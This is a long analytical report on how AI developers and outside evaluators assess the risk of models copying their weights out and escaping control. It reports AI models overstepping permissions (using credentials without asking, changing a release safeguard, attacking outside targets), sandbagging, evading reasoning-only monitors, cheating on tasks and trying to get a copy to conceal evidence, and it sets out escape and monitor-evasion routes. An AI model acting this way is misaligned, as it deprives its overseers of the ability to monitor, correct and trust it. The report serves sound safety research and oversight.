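Anthropic's reports describe several ways it addresses evaluation awareness. The company tries to make its tests realistic, and in August it said it had stress-tested the assessment and believed it to be robust to this problem. It has also done limited work on the internal workings of its models, which doesn't rely only on how they behave. Finally, it draws on what it sees in ordinary use inside and outside the company, where a model has less reason to think it is being tested.

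The evidence from ordinary use is the best of these answers, but it depends on Claim 1. A model that behaves well only to avoid getting caught might do so in ordinary use too. In April, Anthropic considered whether a misaligned model might do nothing noticeable for months to avoid exposure. It thought this very unlikely for models at or below the level of Opus 4.6, because such a model would have made mistakes that gave it away. The argument is fairly persuasive for those models, but less so for Mythos 5 and Model 2, which are more capable and might make fewer mistakes.

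A small experiment in November shows how quickly this can change. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line in the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated about as often with the line (53% of runs) as without it (57%), but Fable 5.2's rate dropped from 34% to 7% when the line was added.

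The post calls its results very tentative, and they come from a single, rather obvious trap. Neither model was among those Anthropic assessed in August. Still, if the difference is real, a model's response to being tested changed sharply between two neighbouring versions. That would weaken any argument that a new model is safe because it resembles the last one, and it is close to the sudden change Anthropic listed among its limitations.

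### METR's verdict on the August case

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's August argument in October. According to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR can hold both positions because a conclusion can be right even if the argument for it is incomplete. It might, for instance, have its own reasons to think that current models can't yet sustain a catastrophic plan.

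METR's agreement carries some weight because METR doesn't always agree with Anthropic. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a different part of the February report, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already.

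The October review of misalignment was less thorough, however. Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence Anthropic presented, but not whether that evidence was complete, which is the harder question for Claim 1.

Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. This review can't count as independent support for Claim 1, since the claim concerns whether Claude models could be misleading the company. A model may well spot errors in reasoning, though, and Claude can read a 186-page report more carefully than most people would.

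### Inclination and stakes after the summer of 2026

Claim 2, that known misalignment has low expected harm, rests largely on Anthropic's interpretation of its models' goals. The company had seen the models break rules, but it didn't think they had any goal beyond doing well at the task. Shortly before Anthropic published the report, Mythos 5, one of the two main models in the assessment, took unauthorised actions on the live internet in the UK AI Security Institute's incident. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts by then.

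On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the summer's incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither problem involves a lasting wish to escape, so the diagnosis is consistent with the company's argument in Claim 2. But it is less reassuring about self-exfiltration than it may seem, because a model without dangerous goals might still copy itself just to finish a task. Anthropic's February case had treated the lack of such goals as evidence against an attempt.

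A task-driven escape would probably be easier to catch, because a model that copies itself to meet a deadline has little reason to prepare for months, hide its reasoning or plan how the copy will survive. Of the three types of misalignment, the known type therefore makes an attempt most plausible but a well-planned escape least likely. A pervasively misaligned model is much less likely to exist, but it would have reason to wait for a good opportunity and prepare to run outside the developer's systems.

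If such a model existed and could hide its plans, Anthropic would have to rely on safeguards that block an escape and on the limited stakes if one succeeded. Neither requires the model to be honest, because a network control that limits large transfers works whatever the model intends, and an escaped copy still has to pay for its hardware. But both depend on the model's capabilities, and Anthropic's detailed assessment of an escaped copy's prospects covered Opus 4.6, not the stronger models in the August report.

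## How do OpenAI and Google DeepMind assess the risk?

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has a threshold for self-exfiltration, so both assess it indirectly, through tests and rules meant for other risks. OpenAI tests whether a model can hack, hide from monitors or overstep its instructions, and one of its 2026 tests includes secretly transferring protected weights. Google DeepMind uses its framework to assess stealth and a model's effect on AI research, and asks for more evidence as those abilities grow. OpenAI's results provide substantial evidence about whether its models could begin an escape. But unlike Anthropic in its risk reports, OpenAI doesn't use those results in its system cards to argue that an escape would fail.

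### From o3 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, was the first under the current version of the Preparedness Framework, which had just moved autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) to the list of risks without thresholds. The 2024 GPT-4o card reported 100 trials on ARA tasks, but the o3 card includes no tests of ARA or self-exfiltration.

The nearest substitute for testing whether o3 could take its own weights was a simulated break-in. OpenAI built a copy of a small online retailer's network, with deliberate weaknesses, and gave o3 access to one machine. From there, o3 had to reach the company's cloud storage and steal sensitive data. A model taking its own weights would have to do something similar against much better defences. o3 never succeeded unaided or with a rough plan to follow. It succeeded fairly reliably only when OpenAI gave it part of the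 attack code.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such results, determined that o3 was below the High threshold in all three Tracked Categories. OpenAI therefore did not have to write a Safeguards Report, its internal account of why a model's protections are good enough. For self-exfiltration, this was a sound argument from inability, since a model that can't break into a weakly defended system is very unlikely to steal its own weights from OpenAI.

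OpenAI could not make that argument for long. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and on 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, explains the rating. Without expert guidance, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack from them in 29 hours. The attack first worked only on a build without some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted it to the official release within another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

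Another test, Sandbox Bench, is closer to the problem of escape. It contains 22 pieces of software modelled on the kinds OpenAI uses internally, including programs that run code and proxies that control outgoing traffic. Astra broke into 10 of them, including one of the three traffic proxies, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into one. OpenAI notes that further layers of security surround this software. The security firm Irregular, which also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results therefore show that Astra could defeat some layers of security, but not that it could have broken out of OpenAI.

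### Hacking and research ability as tripwires

Thresholds for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement can give early warning of self-exfiltration, because a model able to escape would probably cross one of them first. To reach its own weights, a closed model would normally have to get past isolation, access controls and limits on outgoing traffic. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers comparable attacks on other people's systems. A model meets it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI can test for these abilities in a laboratory without putting any weights at risk.

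Self-improvement is a less direct warning sign. A model that did much of OpenAI's research would learn how the company stores and runs its models. Reaching the High level triggers security controls that are among the most useful safeguards against an escape. OpenAI rated Astra below High, although it solved 32 of 41 bugs from the company's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days.

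The cybersecurity tripwire would miss a model that already has the access it needs. For example, a model that maintains a company's storage systems could copy files using its existing permissions, without hacking anything. Some of Astra's worst actions in a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work were misuses of access like this. In one case it used a service's credentials without asking, and in another it changed a safeguard on software releases to finish the job.

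A company also can't discover that a model has crossed a threshold until the model exists. OpenAI made its August announcement the day after reaching its conclusion, which it based on test results from the previous few days. Staff were already using Astra internally by then. If Astra had been inclined to escape, the riskiest period would have been before that announcement, when it may already have had Critical abilities without the matching safeguards.

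OpenAI had already strengthened some protections by then in response to the Hugging Face incident that summer, in which agents running one of its cyber evaluations had compromised another company's systems. Astra was not involved. OpenAI says it then paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to harden its infrastructure. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer. It restarted a large one on 28 August, four days before confirming that Astra was Critical, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

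OpenAI treated unauthorised actions by Astra as a separate risk from misuse by people, during both development and release. This part of its cybersecurity assessment comes closest to self-exfiltration. It covers a model that gains substantial unauthorised access or evades security controls without being asked to. But a stolen or escaped copy of Astra is not among the three catastrophes OpenAI describes in its cyber threat model, which are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure and a major intrusion into the financial system.

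### Could Astra move weights unnoticed?

The most relevant test in the Astra card is OAI-repo Sabotage v2. OpenAI started from real coding sessions by its employees and rebuilt the services around them, such as storage and access control, in an isolated environment. It gave the model an ordinary coding task and a secret one, and told it to hide the secret task from monitors. The secret tasks included disabling monitoring, deploying an unapproved version of a model and transferring protected weights. The model received step-by-step instructions in some runs and had to work out a method itself in others. Monitors that had not seen the secret instructions then judged what it did.

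The results depended heavily on what the monitor had access to. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only its written reasoning, especially when it was given instructions. It almost never evaded a highly sensitive monitor, designed for the test, that also had access to its actions. Results for OpenAI's actual monitoring system fell in between, with Astra sometimes avoiding the highest-priority alert, which pages the security team.

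A lower-priority alert might be enough for most kinds of sabotage, since staff could undo the damage the next day, but they could not recall weights that had already left. The size of the weights and limits on outgoing traffic might still give the company time to respond. OpenAI's written findings combine all the sabotage tasks, without a separate success rate for transferring weights. The test also ends at the transfer, so it provides no evidence about whether Astra could run a copy of itself elsewhere.

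Astra's written reasoning has become less reliable as evidence. One test measures how well a model can control its reasoning when told to, for instance by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments) long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra can also do more without writing its reasoning down. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that it could solve maths problems this way that take a person about 31 minutes, up from under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

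OpenAI also has some reassuring evidence. It gave Astra maths problems that the model could solve only by reasoning in writing, and told it to solve them secretly while doing other work. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. If an escape takes long, careful planning, Astra would probably still have to write the plan down where the monitor could read it. Anthropic makes a similar argument about Opus 4.6. This argument will weaken if models keep improving at unwritten reasoning.

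Sandbagging is a more serious problem, because it could disable the tripwires. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on an internal software engineering benchmark and to conceal that it was doing so. A monitor reading its reasoning caught none of these cases. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because Astra was following instructions, the result doesn't suggest that it held back in its real assessments. Sandbagging also doesn't cast doubt on the Critical rating for hacking, since a model can't fake a working attack. The rating below High for self-improvement is more vulnerable to sandbagging, because it relies on the model having tried.

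OpenAI promises not to accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It does not state the limit in the card, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to it.

### Would Astra try?

OpenAI bases its case for releasing Astra mainly on the model's behaviour. It calls alignment its main way of preventing harm and treats monitoring as a second layer.

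One of OpenAI's tests followed from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted vulnerable services nearby that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on those services in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had not trained Astra on copies of this test, but had penalised it for cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The result is encouraging but narrow, since the test covers only two planted services in one type of exercise.

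UK AISI got less encouraging results when it simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out using it. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, and UK AISI could not yet tell how much that affected its behaviour. The difference suggests that clear instructions help a great deal, but a developer can't write a rule for every route a model might take, and an escape could well follow one that nobody anticipated.

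OpenAI also tried to estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary work. It had Astra redo the last turn of 54,218 past tasks from employees' use of Codex, its coding tool. A monitor flagged 34 of these turns (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour that a user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged none as part of a broader misaligned plan, the category that would include a deliberate escape.

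Zero cases in 54,218 tasks is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 18,000. More importantly, each simulation covered only one turn, so it could easily miss a plan spread over many sessions. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulations, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra's advantage remained about the same.

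Longer tasks give a model more chances to overstep. On 29 September, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and each have their own cloud computer. In one test, a dot had to keep track of what it was allowed to do across a series of related tasks. It committed moderate violations in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. It committed no severe violations. This is some of OpenAI's most direct evidence on long-running autonomy, and it shows a model gradually losing track of its limits rather than trying to escape them.

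### Who decides, and what the legal framework adds

For Astra, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership made the decision. Both used an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI included only a summary of it in the system card because some details could help attackers. In September, the group made a similar recommendation on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI treats as High but not Critical in cybersecurity. Readers can see the conclusions and much of the test evidence, but not what the group was unsure about or whether anyone disagreed.

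The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers OpenAI's legal duties, requires an assessment of loss of control itself. OpenAI commits to estimating the severity and probability of the resulting harm, and to documenting why the remaining risk is acceptable. The document must include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Applied to self-exfiltration, this could produce an argument much like Anthropic's. For example, the justification might no longer hold if monitors couldn't see the model's reasoning.

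The Astra card gives no such justification for loss of control and no probability, and it does not place the model in any of the framework's three tiers. Astra has some features of the second tier, which describes expert-level models that can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. It evaded monitors that had access only to its reasoning, but usually not those that also had access to its actions. OpenAI could reasonably place Astra in the second tier or below it, and a published explanation would show how OpenAI interprets "reliably".

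### How Google DeepMind applies its levels

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, using what it calls early warning evaluations. These test for the specific threats behind each threshold in its framework. If the model reaches no threshold, the company treats the risk as acceptable without further argument. The lowest misalignment threshold covers stealth and situational awareness. A model that is poor at both would therefore pass, on the reasoning that it couldn't seriously undermine human control even if it tried.

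If a model reaches the stealth threshold, the periodic risk assessments also cover high-risk internal use. Based on these assessments, the company may add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

The requirements become stricter once a model reaches one of the two ML R&D thresholds. The company must then add a safety case to its risk assessment, and an internal governance body, which the framework does not name, must accept the remaining risk. Both must happen before the company releases the model externally or uses it internally in high-risk ways, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. These internal uses are also the most likely to bring a model close to its own weights.

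In a safety case about self-exfiltration, a developer might argue that a model could not get past the controls around its weights, citing failed attempts by testers and the model itself to break them. The framework gives a similar example of useful evidence, namely tests suggesting that neither outside attackers nor "the model in question" could circumvent the safeguards. The developer could also argue that the model has shown no inclination to escape. Either argument could be persuasive, but the framework doesn't require a safety case to address self-exfiltration in particular.

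Google DeepMind's lower ML R&D threshold could also be reached too late, because it applies to a model that people have already used to accelerate AI progress substantially. A new model can't meet that definition until staff have used it for research, which is itself a high-risk internal use. The company tries to address this with alert thresholds, which give early warning that a model may soon reach a critical level. It sets these for the ML R&D thresholds but not for the stealth one.

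Google DeepMind also exempts further development from the approval process for misalignment safeguards. It still requires adequate security for the weights during development, a requirement that matters more for self-exfiltration than the approval process. But a model can act while still in training, as OpenAI recognised when it extended its monitoring of Astra to training runs. Under Google DeepMind's rules, a model could continue training without anyone having accepted the risk that it was misaligned, as long as the company judged its security adequate.

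The framework sets out rules, while Google's model cards and related reports show whether a particular Gemini model has reached the stealth threshold. Under the framework, the company aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This commitment doesn't cover models that have reached only the stealth threshold.

### What readers can learn about an escape

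| | Anthropic's 2026 risk reports | OpenAI's Astra system card | Google DeepMind's framework 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is self-exfiltration a pathway of its own? | Yes | No, but unauthorised model actions are | No; one sentence on security |
| Is there an argument that safeguards would stop it? | Yes, as part of a case about irreversible threats | No separate argument | Not in the framework; a safety case could include one |
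| Is there an assessment of how an escaped copy would fare? | Yes, for Claude Opus 4.6 | No | No |
| Is there an overall rating for misalignment risk? | Low in August | None | None, since it does not assess particular models |

Readers who doubt that Claude would reveal its plans in writing can see which conclusions in Anthropic's reports depend on that assumption. For Astra, they have to build the argument themselves from OpenAI's test results. Those results give outsiders useful evidence about the model's inclinations and about detection, including some that reflects badly on OpenAI, such as how often its own monitors fail.

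OpenAI publishes much less on whether it could block an attempt. It lists encryption of saved copies of Astra, access controls, limits on outgoing traffic, and "dedicated detections and controls to mitigate model-weight exfiltration". It also continuously tests the boundaries of its sandboxes. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds approval by more than one person and attempts by testers to break in. Neither document reports how well these measures worked, which is the most important gap because an escape can't be undone.

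The Astra card also does not cover what an escaped copy could do. Anthropic thought that a copy of Opus 4.6 might soon run out of money or break down. That may not apply to Astra, which is much better at breaking into computers and so might not need to rent them. But Astra probably needs a lot of specialised hardware, whose owners would have reason to notice an intruder. OpenAI is well placed to estimate which of these matters more, since it knows the model's size and what hardware it needs to run.

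The need for secrecy only partly explains these omissions. An attacker could use a description of how OpenAI isolates its weights, or of how a test got past a monitor. But a success rate for the weight-transfer task alone, or an estimate of how long an escaped copy could keep running, would give an attacker little help. OpenAI already publishes comparable figures for hacking and sandbagging.

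## What do METR and other outside evaluators contribute?

AI developers often show outside evaluators things they won't publish. For self-exfiltration, this can include unreleased models, the reasoning those models write out, records of past incidents, and details of how staff use and monitor agents. METR says its purpose is to find out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them.

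### From ARC Evals to METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center. The team ran the oldest test listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, dated 17 March 2023, on GPT-4 and Claude in partnership with the developers. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave the centre, and that December it became an independent non-profit called METR.

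A week after announcing the split, the team published the basic components of a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer ties its planned safeguards to measured levels of ability. Anthropic adopted the first such policy the same month. METR now keeps a list of companies' safety policies, including those of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and in December 2025 it updated its survey of what the policies have in common. The list and survey make it easy to see when one company lacks a commitment that others have made, but they cover written policies, which may differ from what companies do.

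For most of its history METR measured what agents can do. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions that nobody intended, and whether people could detect and contain those actions. Its work now takes five main forms:

| Form of work | What METR receives | What it produces | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | Temporary access to the model, usually with some company information | A short summary, often for the system card | Roughly how capable the model is compared with earlier ones |
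| Reviewing a company's risk report | The report, sometimes with confidential passages and other data | A published opinion on its conclusions | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence METR saw |
| Assessing a whole company periodically | Access to its best internal models, and confidential information on how it uses and monitors them | A private report for each company and a public one | The risk from all the company's models at one time |
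| Investigating an incident | Evidence of what the agents did and how they reasoned | A published account | What probably happened, and why |
| Working inside a company | Access like an employee's | Findings on particular systems or practices | Whether safeguards work as the company believes |

METR can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees. It worked with developers on 12 of the 15 evaluation reports it lists. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their weights.

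### GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. OpenAI provided the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual guardrails. It also let METR read the model's raw written reasoning and updated its answers to a questionnaire about its models and how it uses them. METR agreed not to disclose confidential information, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication.

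METR gave the model its standard software tasks to estimate its time horizon. The model cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating:

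| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would take well over a year to grow that much. Discarding the cheating attempts did not solve the problem, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

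It is unclear whether cheating should count as failure when evaluators measure self-exfiltration risk. An escaping model would have no rules to follow, and much of escaping is finding a route that nobody intended, so the usual method of counting cheating as failure probably understates how resourceful the model is. But counting cheating as success overstates how long a project the model could sustain, because a model that finds the answer to a 40-hour task in a hidden file has not shown that it can do 40 hours of work.

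METR based its conclusion mostly on other evidence, namely benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research. It therefore did not believe the model would enable fully automated AI research or reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This was a fairly modest claim, since OpenAI had placed the model below the High threshold, which is lower than Critical.

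METR gave no separate verdict on replication. It had given one as recently as November 2025, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and called it a low-risk incremental improvement for both automated research and rogue replication. That model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, which made it easier to argue that the model lacked the necessary ability.

METR focused the June test on ability because it thought that limits on ability were still doing more than alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. But it learned, from its own observations and from incidents OpenAI shared, that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught the misbehaviour and disclosed it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credited the detection partly to OpenAI's extensive monitoring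 of internal use. It also approved of OpenAI's choice not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could push a model to hide its intentions.

That inference is less convincing for a planned escape, which would be much harder to notice than open cheating. In some of the incidents, the model also tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR said it might become *more* concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It said that distinguishing a safer model from one that hides its behaviour better requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing doesn't provide.

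### Claude Opus 5.5 and the growing reliance on company information

METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on 22 September. METR wanted to find out whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It gave the model five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested conceptual reasoning using a set of rated arguments.

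The second question is about the company's recent past, so METR could not answer it by testing the model alone. METR cautioned that it had not checked whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in Anthropic's own policy, and that it had not assessed the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that the model was far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. Its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. Anthropic described the results of external testing as consistent with this conclusion. These findings are at best indirect evidence about self-exfiltration.

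METR's other tests of Claude models in 2026 show why it has come to rely more on what companies tell it. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR did not have enough harder ones ready to find that limit. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

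By September, METR had come to rely mainly on company information. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on Anthropic's scores for 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one of its employees, and what METR already knew about earlier models. METR supplemented this evidence with its own tests.

The questionnaire developed from a checklist that METR first used with GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. A company knows things that testing can't easily reveal, such as how it trained the model and whether similar models have behaved oddly inside the company. But if an answer is wrong or incomplete, an evaluator with only temporary access to the model has little chance of noticing.

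### Reviews, investigations and work inside a company

How much METR can establish by reviewing a risk report also depends on what other information it has. METR received an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 for its March 2026 review. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the August report. METR had a private version of the report for the November review of the section on automated research. It also had extensive other non-public data, which it was using for a wider assessment of how much AI had sped up work at Anthropic.

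In the November review, METR found it plausible that models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The October and November reviews covered different risks, so they don't prove that more access leads to more disagreement. But an evaluator with the underlying data has a better chance of noticing what the company left out.

Whole-company assessments examine a company rather than a single document or model. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 was the first it published that covered several companies. Four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR says that its broad analysis and deep access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

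Incidents provide evidence of how agents behave outside designed tests. In July 2026, METR published a guide to the questions an incident investigation should answer, the access it might need and how to share the findings. METR applied this kind of approach in its August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Such an investigation can explain an event well only if the records are complete. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as critical security systems. An agent that exfiltrated itself could alter the logs to hide both the copy and the route it took.

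Working inside a company lets evaluators examine systems that the company would not send outside. METR employees have spent three weeks each at Anthropic and OpenAI stress-testing systems that monitor internal agents, and found new weaknesses at both. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR much broader, continuing "employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would verify that Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

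Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are too general to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should act more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them. They should also publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other companies can copy what works and outside scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the developers.

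The two roles suit different parts of the self-exfiltration problem. An embedded evaluator could verify a specific claim, such as the claim that a network control limits how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Cotra's approach seems more promising for the claim that a model is unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which has no agreed test, although the most useful evidence may also be the hardest to publish. For instance, METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report but did not release its prompts or code.

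### Why testing at release comes too late

METR argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing the risk from AI models, because models can be dangerous before public deployment. Developers often use a new model for their own coding and research before releasing it. During that time, an outsider could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could act against the company.

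The argument is especially strong for self-exfiltration, because a model is closest to its weights when it works on the company's internal systems. Its best opportunities to take them would probably come during that work, which could begin months before an outside tester sees the model.

METR (2026) published its summary of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but based it on observations from 23 September, 47 days earlier. METR thought the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. By the time the summary appeared, METR had finished its wider assessment at Anthropic and told readers to rely on that instead, because it drew on much more internal information. At the recent rate of progress, time horizons grow by about a third in 47 days, so by the time a release test is published, the model it covers may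 no longer be the developer's most capable.

METR instead proposes paying more attention to what happens before release. A company would monitor its internal agents closely, publish how it decides whether to build more capable models, and give whistleblowers stronger protection. Outsiders would assess the whole company at regular intervals, whether or not a release was planned. METR considers these assessments much more promising for misalignment risks than the current practice of examining a single model when it is released.

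Regular assessments also have a timing problem. At the recent pace, time horizons roughly triple between two assessments six months apart, and a company could start using a far more capable model the day after the evaluators leave. Tests at release can help fill that gap. METR used its Frontier Risk Report as background when it tested Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, so it could focus on what had changed. Release also gives the public access to the model, so testing then is important for assessing misuse risk, even if it comes late for assessing the risk of escape.

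### The October 2026 proposal

In October 2026, METR proposed a way for developers to work with it to produce and share evidence about loss of control. The proposal has three parts:

- **Alignment:** METR would analyse a developer's internal incidents, and whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.
- **Control:** it would analyse whether the developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them.
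- **AI R&D acceleration:** it would analyse how much AI automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

The first part responds to the difficulty METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol. If incidents become rarer after a company changes its training, METR would try to learn whether the model's aims had improved or whether it had only stopped showing signs of bad aims. This might involve comparing versions of the model from before and after the change, which a developer can do easily but an outsider can't do without the developer's help. This work also marks a change in METR's priorities, since its plans a year earlier (METR, 2025) named capabilities, monitoring and risk assessment as its three main areas and aimed only to begin work on alignment safety cases in 2026.

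Self-exfiltration fits most naturally under control. An evaluator could ask whether an agent with the same permissions as a company's research agents could reach the weights and finish transferring them without triggering an alert. A good answer would provide evidence about whether safeguards would block an attempt, which OpenAI's Astra system card lacks. The third part affects how long that answer remains valid, because if AI is making a company's progress much faster, a finding that its agents can't escape may be out of date within weeks.

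All three parts concern what happens inside the developer. They would provide much less evidence about whether a copy could find hardware, pay for it and stay online. Other organisations have done more of the work on those later stages.

### How the other evaluators divide the work

The UK AI Security Institute uses RepliBench to study much of what happens after a model's weights leave the developer's systems. It also studies the earlier stages by testing for unauthorised actions, sandbagging and unwritten reasoning. It has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so its results are a useful comparison with what each company reports about itself. METR partners with the institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which supervises the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

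The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. It focuses on national security risks, particularly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its cybersecurity work is relevant to self-exfiltration for the same reason that OpenAI's cyber thresholds are. METR belongs to a NIST consortium on AI safety. In 2024, it urged the AI Safety Institute to give developers more guidance on capability elicitation, or how hard testers should try to bring out a model's full abilities.

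Apollo Research concentrates on whether a model would deceive people. It says it aims to detect models that can evade standard safety tests, deceive strategically and pursue misaligned goals. Meinke and colleagues at Apollo ran the 2024 experiments on models facing replacement.

In May 2026, Apollo argued that evaluators need deeper "white-box" access because models that recognise a test can undermine the result. This access lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, so in principle they could look for signs that a model had recognised a test even if it never wrote this down. This would not fully solve the problem, because the UK AI Security Institute's similar method for detecting sandbagging became less accurate with a larger model.

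Redwood Research works mainly on AI control, designing safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. For example, it has described how to separate an agent's tools from the server that holds the weights. Redwood and METR share some expertise. A Redwood employee joined METR for its work at OpenAI, and Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood and Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Opus, is now on METR's technical staff.

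## What did METR find inside four companies in early 2026?

METR published its Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026, after studying how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents for their own work. It assessed whether those agents could start a rogue deployment and how hard that deployment would be for the company to find and shut down. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. Its evidence mostly concerns what agents could do inside a company, so it is more informative about the early steps of an escape than the later ones.

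### How the assessment worked

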